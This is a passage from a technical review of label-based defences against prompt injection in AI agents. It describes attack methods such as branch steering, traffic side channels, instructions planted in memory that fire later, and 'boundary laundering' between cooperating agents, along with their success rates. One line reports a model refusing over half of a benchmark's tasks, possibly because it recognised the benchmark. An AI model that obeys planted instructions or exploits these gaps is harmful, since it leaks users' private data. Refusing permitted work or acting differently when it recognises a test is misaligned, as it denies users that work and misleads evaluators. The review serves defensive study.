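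Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's label policies because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click might open a menu or confirm a payment. They tested two other defences:

- **Checking the page's code.** This caught fake banners in standard Google image adverts, because the code marked that part of the page as an advertisement. It failed when the attacker could write the advert's own code.
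- **Asking a second vision model.** This model struggled to distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without blocking legitimate clicks. Small changes to an advert's pixels also got past it, even when the researchers made it strict enough to raise many false alarms.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what each branch can do. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, their system, COBRA, sets the sites and tools each branch may use. It can also restrict particular values, such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary software then checks the requests leaving the computer, so it doesn't have to interpret the agent's clicks.

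On the team's own benchmark, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain version of the two-model design. COBRA reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97% of the plain version's performance on ordinary tasks. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks COBRA's limits, so the zero rate does not account for harm done within those limits.

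In outside tests, COBRA's protection depended on how detailed its limits were. When it had only a list of allowed sites, it blocked all five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused an allowed one. With an approved list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19, but most sites don't publish such a list. COBRA also made a capable agent less useful. Within five attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% with COBRA.

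### Timing and other side channels

A side channel reveals information through a measurable by-product of a computation, such as how long it takes. Costa and colleagues explicitly leave timing and the length of network packets out of their model.

Assistants often send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a person on the same café Wi-Fi, can infer from these patterns whether a conversation is about a particular sensitive topic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) finds that traffic can also reveal which specialised agent someone uses. Regular use of an agent for diagnosing diseases, for example, suggests that the user is a doctor.

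Providers can hide the sizes by padding the data. According to *NetEcho* (2025), Cloudflare padded all its traffic, while OpenAI and some others padded only their web chatbots. An assistant that connected to a model in another way might therefore have lacked this protection. Labels cannot prevent this leak, because it happens even when the right person receives the right reply.

### Altered text that breaks no rule

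As with CaMeL's corrupted summaries, labels do not show whether text is true or appropriate. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of two comments posted to the same page, one polite and one offensive. If the user asked for a comment, a request to post either one looks valid. Similarly, a checkout request may list only the items, so the agent has to read the total from the screen, where a fake price in an advert may look genuine.

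Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The attacker had replaced the contents of a payment file, as in one of the successful attacks on CaMeL. Without `endorse`, Randori blocked the false payment, but it also could not have paid a genuine bill from that file.

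## Memory and teams of agents

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, but many assistants keep notes between conversations, and some hand parts of a job to other agents. In both cases, text moves out of the context where the program was tracking it and into another. If its label doesn't move with it, the program can no longer determine who is allowed to read the text or who might have written it.

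### A clinic note from Monday to Friday

Suppose on Monday the user asks the assistant to put the clinic appointment in the calendar. The assistant reads the clinic letter and saves the note "At the clinic on Thursday morning" to memory. In another conversation that day, it reads an email in which the stranger claims that the user likes Project X reports copied to an outside address, and it saves the claim as the user's preference.

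On Friday, the user asks for a message telling the manager why Thursday's milestone slipped. After the agent reads Ana's and Ben's reports, its context is trusted, and the user and the manager may read it. The agent then searches its memory and finds one of the two notes.

| Note found on Friday | Context if the program saved no labels | Context if it saved them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic appointment | Trusted, {user, manager} | Trusted, {user} |
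| Copying reports to the outside address | Trusted, {user, manager} | Untrusted, {user, manager} |

Without its label, the clinic note looks like something the manager may read. A message that mentions the clinic then satisfies both the trusted-action rule and the permitted-flow rule, so even a program that enforces both would send it. With the label, the permitted-flow rule blocks the message. A design like FIDES could instead hide the note in a variable and let the agent write the message from the reports alone.

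Losing the label on the false preference does slightly less damage. The context stays trusted, so a program that requires passing only one of the two rules would send the reports to the stranger, but one that requires passing both would block them because the stranger is not a permitted reader. If the label is saved, the copy fails both rules.

In a similar example from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and writes it into an operations report on day 4. Their system, NeuroTaint, can connect the two events because it saves its tracking records after the first session and reloads them later. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry itself. It also notes that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could change them.

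### Attacks that wait in memory

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed attacks on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and when the assistant reads it, a hidden instruction enters its memory. The instruction does nothing until the user mentions a subject such as health, tax or a legal dispute. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

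An automated search kept rewriting the emails to make them more effective, and the team tested the best ones on new cases. After 100 harmless conversations, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini.

The team then saved a trusted or untrusted label with each memory entry. If the assistant retrieved an untrusted entry, the program then treated the whole conversation as untrusted and blocked all outgoing email. No attack succeeded, but with Gemini and a searchable memory of past conversations, the assistant's average success rate across seven kinds of task fell from 99% to 71%, mainly because it could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply. A simpler defence, which saved only the user's own messages, let 5% of attacks through and kept the average task success rate at 89%.

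The zero attack success rate depends on every entry having the right label. Das and colleagues exclude cases where an agent rewrites untrusted text into a note marked as trusted. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with other models and recorded a 10% attack success rate against this policy in two set-ups with GLM-5. A policy that blocks all sending after the agent reads untrusted text should stop every attack, so either some labels were missing or the two teams scored attacks differently. The labels also record only integrity (whether an entry is trusted), so if the user typed a diagnosis on Monday, the policy would let the assistant send it to their manager on Friday.

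PerMIT hides untrusted notes from the planner model until a person or a checking model approves the exact text for use with a particular tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking its own requests, the assistant averaged 93% across the seven kinds of task, compared with 28% to 51% under the label policy, and no attack succeeded. PerMIT suits integrity better than privacy, because an approval covers the text and the tool but not the rest of the call, such as the recipient. If the user approves a clinic detail for an email to the clinic, and separately approves the manager's address, the assistant could later email that detail to the manager without asking again.

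### One label per conversation or per note

The simplest way to label a note is to copy the label of the whole context. But after an assistant has read the inbox, every note it saves in that conversation would be labeled untrusted and probably readable only by the user, even a note that the user prefers short messages. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes labels for whole sessions as sound but impractical for interactive agents, and instead estimates which passages support each note and gives the note only their labels. An attacker can make this estimate wrong with text that blurs where a note came from, so *AgentKernel* also keeps a fixed list of permitted operations that applies even when a label is wrong.

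Some memory systems make this harder by merging notes. In the widely used Mem0, a separate model condenses each turn of a conversation into short facts and reconciles them with older ones. A single fact may then draw on several conversations, so it would need the join of their labels.

Labels can also go out of date, for example when a note's list of readers includes a colleague who has since left the project. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), current defences typically check memory entries only when an agent writes them. Deleting an entry may not remove its influence, since later notes may have drawn on it.

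Shared memory creates another risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes an assistant that learns one scientist's methods and saves them in a research group's shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the assistant reveals the scientist's unpublished project. The paper's proposed design, Trinity, uses ordinary software to label everything that enters or leaves memory. A note may go only into a memory area at least as restricted as the note's sources, and the software blocks writing to shared memory by default. Exceptions require a separate, logged action.

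Bhattarai and Vu report no experiments. They set targets of no leaks between memory areas, fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked and less than a 10% drop in completed tasks. Tests of a later system, SPA, suggest that the last two targets will be hard to meet.

### SPA

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, adapt CaMeL's approach of planning first to an assistant with memory. The planner model needs to know that a saved result exists, but it doesn't need to see the contents. SPA therefore stores each result's value, label and description separately. A request goes through these steps:

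1. The planner model receives the request, a list of tools and the descriptions of saved results. Each description gives the result's format and meaning, and the request that produced it.
2. The planner model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch and loop.
3. Ordinary software checks that the plan is well formed.
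4. The software works out the labels for the whole plan before any tool runs. Each tool has a limit on how secret its inputs may be and a minimum level of trust for them. Steps inside a branch also take on the label of the branch's condition.
5. If every step passes, an interpreter runs the plan exactly as written.
6. The program saves each new result with its label and description. A later plan can use the value only through a retrieve step, which brings the label back too.

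If a check fails, the request ends, and the planner model gets no second attempt. Unlike CaMeL, SPA can therefore reject a forbidden plan before it runs.

In the paper's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put a malicious instruction and a false account number in the invoice. The instruction can't change Tuesday's plan, because the planner model sees only a description of the invoice. The account number still has its untrusted label, so the label check rejects the payment. SPA has no way to endorse data, so it would also reject payment of a genuine invoice.

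Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a new version of it that splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. Later requests depend on results from earlier ones.

| Label checks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | Split tasks: completed | Split tasks: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| On | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

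The checks reduced the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half. On the split tasks, they stopped about 45% of runs, usually because a plan gave untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs. The 0.2% is about two attacks, and AgentDojo counted two as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans.

Hiding the saved values from the planner model reduced task completion much less. With label checks off, the agent completed 65.9% of the split tasks when the planner could read the values and 62.5% when it could not. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the right saved result 89.9% of the time when the earlier request had produced one.

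These tests are weak evidence about delayed attacks. Even when the planner model could read saved values with no label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to wait in memory. The much higher success rates in *Trojan Hippo Bench* came from emails written for that purpose, and nobody has reported testing SPA against them.

### When one agent instructs another

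An assistant might use one agent for mail, another for messages and a main agent that divides the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in every agent does not secure the team. In their test, a user asked the assistant to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

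The database agent and the main agent both handled this text safely, storing it in a variable that their planner models never read. But the main agent then inserted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the messaging agent treats the main agent as its user. The messaging agent's planner model therefore read the attacker's instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the details to Julie and to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

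They also prove that untrusted data can shape a plan in any team where an agent has a tool that returns such data. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call one tool and then use the result in a call to another. If the agent with the untrusted data has a subordinate, some request will make it put the data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has a superior instead, some request will make the superior collect the data and send it back in a new instruction.

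The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. For the Project X summary, the difference would look like this:

```python
# One channel: the messaging agent's planner reads the summary
messaging_agent(f"Send this summary to my manager: {summary}")

# Two channels: it reads only the instruction
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'summary' to the user's manager.",
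    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The interpreter prohibits the `message` from depending on the output of any tool, so each agent's plan, and therefore the combined plan, depends only on trusted text. It also keeps the labels on values in `variables` when they pass to the other agent, so a policy can still block the summary at the messaging agent if the summary draws on the clinic letter.

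Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
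|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, tasks it did not refuse | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Stronger models lost less, but Fable 5's figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. The model refused the rest even without an attack, possibly because it recognised the benchmark's style. The tests used no security policies, so they measure whether attackers can change a plan but not whether labels keep private data from the wrong recipient.

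The paper lists several remaining weaknesses. Multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some implicit flows, so untrusted data could still reach the `message` channel unmarked. Attackers can also use branch steering. The guarantee covers only teams in which each agent has one superior, not teams whose agents share memory or talk freely. If an agent kept its conversation history between calls, untrusted text from one call could reach its planner model in a later one.

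### How a team's layout spreads labels

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* examines whether a better arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. It simulates more than 9,000 abstract tasks without using language models. Each task is a set of tool calls. Some calls need the results of others, and some return secret data. The simulation divides the calls among agents connected as a ring, a star with a central agent, a hierarchy, a full mesh or one of five random networks.

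Each agent has one label. Once it receives secret data, even just to pass it on, everything it does afterwards counts as secret. For a task τ and a layout G, the utility loss is

L(τ, G) = tool calls with a secret label / all tool calls

If 8 of 20 calls have a secret label, the loss is 0.4. Part of this is unavoidable because some calls need secret data. The paper therefore compares each layout with an ideal one, G_min, which has a direct link between every two agents that need to share results and no other links:

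L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

If the ideal layout has 7 secret calls, the excess is 0.05. With five agents and four secret sources, the excess was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh had none.

Denser networks spread labels less because agents with a direct link don't have to send secrets through others. In a star network, the central agent handles everything and is soon labelled secret itself. Denser networks also lost less utility, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and utility loss across nine layouts.

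Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each had a separate context. But if every agent is linked to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Giving the tools that return secret data to a few dedicated agents helped too. For a personal assistant, this could mean one agent for medical mail and another for work.

Even the ideal layout lost utility because labels in the simulation can only become stricter, so layout alone cannot prevent label creep. The simulation doesn't include declassification, so we can't tell from it how much utility declassification would restore.

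The loss figure also doesn't measure the share of tasks that fail. A call with a secret label may be harmless, such as one that adds an appointment to the user's own calendar, and the permitted-flow rule would allow a message to someone who may read the secret. The simulation assumes that an agent reads everything it passes on. In multi-CaMeL, the main agent can forward a value its planner model never sees, so a star might lose less in practice than in the simulation.

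## Who writes the rules and when the user is asked

All of these designs enforce labels that someone else has to supply. The FIDES researchers labelled their test data by hand, but a real assistant faces thousands of unlabelled emails and files. *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's actions at the system boundary, needs a policy written in advance that sets how sensitive each party's data is and what each party may receive. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing systems often label data by hand or by its origin, which makes the labels costly and potentially inconsistent.

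### Labels from a real mailbox

The program can start from an email's address fields, treating everyone listed as a permitted reader and the sender as the only writer, much as in the Project X example. But people copy in the wrong colleague, and a mailing list's address does not show who its members are. The sender may also include somebody else's words. If Ana forwards the stranger's email, a program that checks only the sender will label the stranger's instructions as trusted.

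For files, the program could copy the sharing permissions, but these are often too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that includes. If a careless setting lets the whole company open a salary file, the permitted-flow rule will let an agent send the file's contents to anyone there.

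Sender authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the domain it names, could supply the integrity label. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a related Microsoft control, in preview and off by default, that lets administrators stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. Excluding all external mail would remove the stranger's email from the Project X mailbox, but it would remove the clinic letter too. Authentication also cannot show that a sender is honest, or that nobody has taken over a colleague's account.

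Many companies already tag documents as "Confidential" or "Highly Confidential". Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates inherit the highest tag among their sources (Kusenberg, 2026, *Copilot Created the Document*). This works like the join of two labels. But a tag has no effect unless a rule checks for it, and Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that some companies tag files but never write the rule for Copilot.

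Tagging data and writing a rule for it may still not protect it. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails that a rule should have kept from it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) traces this to a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Sensitive mail that nobody has tagged is a separate problem. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for a control that would keep such items out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant.

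*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes that the servers behind an agent's tools should label their data. A server could mark a field as private, or as "unsure", in which case the program would ask the user. This would spare users much of the work, but a dishonest or careless supplier could label data wrongly, so companies might have to restrict agents to vetted suppliers.

### What a list of readers leaves out

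Suppose the user emails a sick-leave note to the personnel department and copies the manager. The note's label correctly lists the manager as a reader. Later the assistant writes the Project X summary and explains a delay by mentioning the user's back operation. The manager is allowed to read the note and all the mail is trusted, so the summary satisfies both the permitted-flow rule and the trusted-action rule. But the user disclosed the operation to arrange an absence, and the manager might well forward a project summary to a client.

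In terms of contextual integrity, the information flow has an appropriate recipient but violates the transmission principle, the conditions under which the recipient received the information. A list of readers records only who may have the information, not those conditions.

A label could also list the purposes for which people may use the data. The note might carry {arranging absence} and the project reports {Project X}. A message drawing on several sources could then serve only the purposes they all share, just as it may go only to readers they all share. After reading both the note and the reports, the agent would have

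{arranging absence} ∩ {Project X} = ∅

and could not send the summary for any purpose. Purpose labels would therefore catch the mistake at the price of more label creep, unless the program hid the note in a variable, as FIDES could.

They would also need much more information from people, who would have to assign purposes to every email and state the purpose of every outgoing message. If a model did this instead, it could misjudge a purpose just as it misjudges what to share. Ganesh and colleagues describe a related tension between making privacy tools adapt to many settings and keeping them easy for ordinary users to understand and control.

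The clinic gate built by Thornton and colleagues is one compromise. Its labels have a field for the transmission principle, but the gate never checks that field. Instead, it uses the reader's job and assignment to the patient as a proxy for the principle. This is reasonable in a clinic, where a nurse assigned to a patient usually needs the record for care. It would not help with the sick-leave note, because the same person manages both the user's absences and Project X.

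### Rules that a model writes for each task

A fixed set of rules cannot suit everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule doesn't suit a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, or one who never wants to share a passport number.

Google researchers have tried writing new rules for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, call their system Conseca. It works like this:

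1. The developer chooses information that outsiders are unlikely to control, such as the user's list of contacts and the names of folders.
2. A model receives the user's request, this information and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a rule for each tool and gives a reason that a person can read.
3. The developer can have the user approve the rules before the agent starts.
4. Ordinary software compares each action the agent proposes with the rules. If it refuses one, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

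The model that writes the rules never reads the body of an email, so text planted there cannot change the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, its rules let the agent send mail only from the user, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. They also banned deletion.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by late 2026. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed rule against deletion. It completed none with a fixed rule against any changes, because every task required a change. In the one attack they tried, an email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user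 asked the agent to "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

That exception reflects a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Like CaMeL's planner, the model cannot predict which actions an unread email will require. They also note that the rules can only be as good as the model's understanding of the task, the user's preferences and social norms.

Their example shows how a generated rule can look right and still be too loose. The pattern for work addresses, as printed, only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.org. The rule also doesn't limit the body of the message, which could mention the clinic. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that a hijacked agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the rules. It also criticises the design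 for assuming that the rule-writing model is safe.

Models make mistakes even when the norm is written down. Thornton and colleagues tested seven model set-ups on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest a useful limit on what may shape a rule. If the user has already approved Alice as a recipient, the agent can look up her address in a trusted directory. A document containing a request to copy in Bob may be relevant to the task, but only the user, or someone the user has authorised, can add him as a recipient.

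### Rules that users write themselves

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that adapt permissions to the user. In those based on security labels, users could often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools. Twelve of the 21 tried to reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting plain language or by predicting the rules from context.

When people write rules, they tend to postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people from outside the software industry to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four. This may be sensible, since the right answer often varies from case to case,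 but most of the protection then depends on how people respond when the assistant asks.

### Approval, endorsement and declassification

An assistant that reaches a blocked action can ask the user for three different things:

- **Approval** lets one tool call run despite the rules. The labels stay the same.
- **Endorsement** marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted, so the agent can read it and still take consequential actions.
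- **Declassification** relaxes a secrecy label, for example by adding the manager to the readers of the clinic letter.

Kolluri and colleagues compare approving individual calls with endorsing data, using the example of an untrusted but harmless email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent simply reads the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again.

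However, ten approvals would give the user ten chances to notice a bad action, and each prompt can show exactly what is about to happen. A user who endorses the whole list instead has to spot the problem in the text beforehand. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item that tells the agent to send the clinic letter to an outside address. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if it satisfies either basic rule, so once the user has endorsed the list, the agent could send the letter without asking again. A program that required both rules would still block it.

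Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their agent because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each message. A user might be happy to tell the manager about Thursday's absence without wanting the clinic letter to become available for every later message.

### PRUDENTIA

In February 2026, the same team, mostly at Microsoft, presented PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. It leaves the enforcement software unchanged but gives the planner model the rules. In FIDES, the planner receives no indication that an action is forbidden until the program blocks it. By then, the planner may already have read something that made its context untrusted.

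PRUDENTIA adds each tool's rule to the tool's description and tells the planner the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The planner then chooses whether to ask the user for endorsement or to accept an untrusted context.

In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner worked out that neither task needed a consequential action after reading. It opened the calendar entries and the email without asking the user for endorsement, and it asked no other questions. If the user had asked it to carry out a to-do list, asking for endorsement first would have been better.

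Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on its user. Let n be the number of tasks and vᵢ the number of calls in task i that the rules allow only with a person's approval.

- **Approvals needed** (which they call HITL load, for "human in the loop") is the sum of vᵢ over the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@k**, the task completion rate with at most k approvals, is the number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k, divided by n.

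TCR@0 therefore counts tasks completed without any approval, and TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals. An endorsement counts as one request to the user.

The team compared the agents on AgentDojo without attacks, running each test five times. The "always asks" agent has no label checks and needs approval for every consequential action.

| Model | Agent | TCR@∞ | Approvals needed | TCR@0 | TCR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
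| GPT-4o | Always asks | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% |
| o3-mini | Always asks | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | Always asks | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% | 68.5% |
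| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | Always asks | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks. With GPT-5, it needed fewer than a fifth as many, or about one for every eleven completed tasks. With GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. Planning around labels seems to require a model that reasons well.

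The number of approvals can also be misleading because it leaves out failed tasks, a flaw TCR@0 does not have. FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o, partly because it completed so few tasks.

### Whether earlier comparisons were unfair

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have made label-based defences look worse than they are. Earlier papers compared the tasks a defended agent completed without approval with all the tasks an undefended agent completed. But many real agents ask before consequential actions, so they could reach the undefended score only with unlimited approvals. In the o4-mini results, the earlier method would show FIDES completing 53.2% of tasks and an undefended agent completing 70.1%. If neither agent may ask for approval, FIDES still completes 53.2%, but the undefended agent completes only 32.8%.

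The argument holds for a user who would otherwise have to approve everything. It is weaker for a user who would let the agent run unsupervised, because that user gets 70.1% from an undefended agent, along with the risk of attack. Products are also moving away from constant prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in its programming agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team plans. An agent with such a check rarely interrupts the user but offers no guarantee, and Kolluri and colleagues did not compare PRUDENTIA with one.

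### WASP

The team also used WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, with simulated versions of the programming site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, while the page contains instructions to do something else. The 84 cases combine 21 attack goals (12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit) with two user tasks and two styles of attack.

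PRUDENTIA labelled everything that site users had written as untrusted and hid it in variables, but left buttons and text boxes visible. Rules restricted clicking, typing and following links. With o4-mini, planted text diverted the undefended agent from its task in 25.0% of the GitLab cases and 52.8% of the Reddit cases. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no user approvals. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks because the planted text could not distract it (72.9% compared with 64.6% on GitLab, and 63.9% compared with 36.1% on Reddit).

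These results provide little evidence about endorsement or planning around labels. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so FIDES performed about as well. The labels were also unusually easy to assign, because the page's structure separates what the site provides from what its users write.

### How well people approve

Kolluri and colleagues evaluate PRUDENTIA by assuming that users make the right decision when asked. For completed tasks without attacks, they assume that a person would approve every call. For attacks on AgentDojo, they assume that a person would notice and stop the harmful calls. They acknowledge that frequent prompts make people careless and leave the design of better prompts to future work.

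Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence against this assumption. Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The rate was low even before fatigue set in, at about 17% early in a session, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its automated check.

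Halving the number of prompts would therefore not make users' answers to the remaining ones reliable. In Yan's study, participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had written rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18.0 for people who were asked about every action. The group with rules approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. The two groups did not see the same prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference, but the study gives no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

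Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. An assistant that learned its rules from past approvals could therefore treat approvals users gave because they were tired as their actual preferences.

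This makes TCR@0 the more dependable of the two measures. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks using only calls that passed the label checks, so an inattentive user could not have weakened the protection. It completed another 7.3% of tasks by prompting the user, and there the protection depended on the user paying attention. Those tasks are also likely to be riskier, since PRUDENTIA asks only when untrusted or restricted data is involved.

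Better permission prompts can help users catch leaks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

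In their study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

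Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence may be due to chance. Labels could supply much of the information such a prompt needs. For the Project X summary, the program could tell the user that the message draws on the clinic letter, which the manager is not allowed to read.

Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had reason to be alert because half of the requests were unsafe. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the prompt spelled out the consequence.

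## Adaptive attacks, running costs and use in products

CaMeL, FIDES and most of their successors stopped nearly every planted instruction in tests on AgentDojo. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and filters looked just as strong against fixed attacks until adaptive attacks defeated most of those filters. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that confidence in the newer designs is premature for the same reason. As late as November, *AutoPI* (2026) reported that researchers still measured most attack success rates using fixed sets of attacks.

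Real attackers adapt to the system they are attacking. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team behind ReLeak used AI agents to write test cases for Copilot, analyse its refusals and adjust the next attempt. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends testing with attacks made for the system in question. In its example, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks developed for the upgrade succeeded far more often than the earlier ones.

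The comparison with filters is limited because the two defences are vulnerable to different attacks. An attacker can get an email past a filter by rewording it, but getting past a label check requires a wrong label, an overly permissive rule, a careless approval or a side channel. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test that would try all of these, but they have run only a small part of it.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

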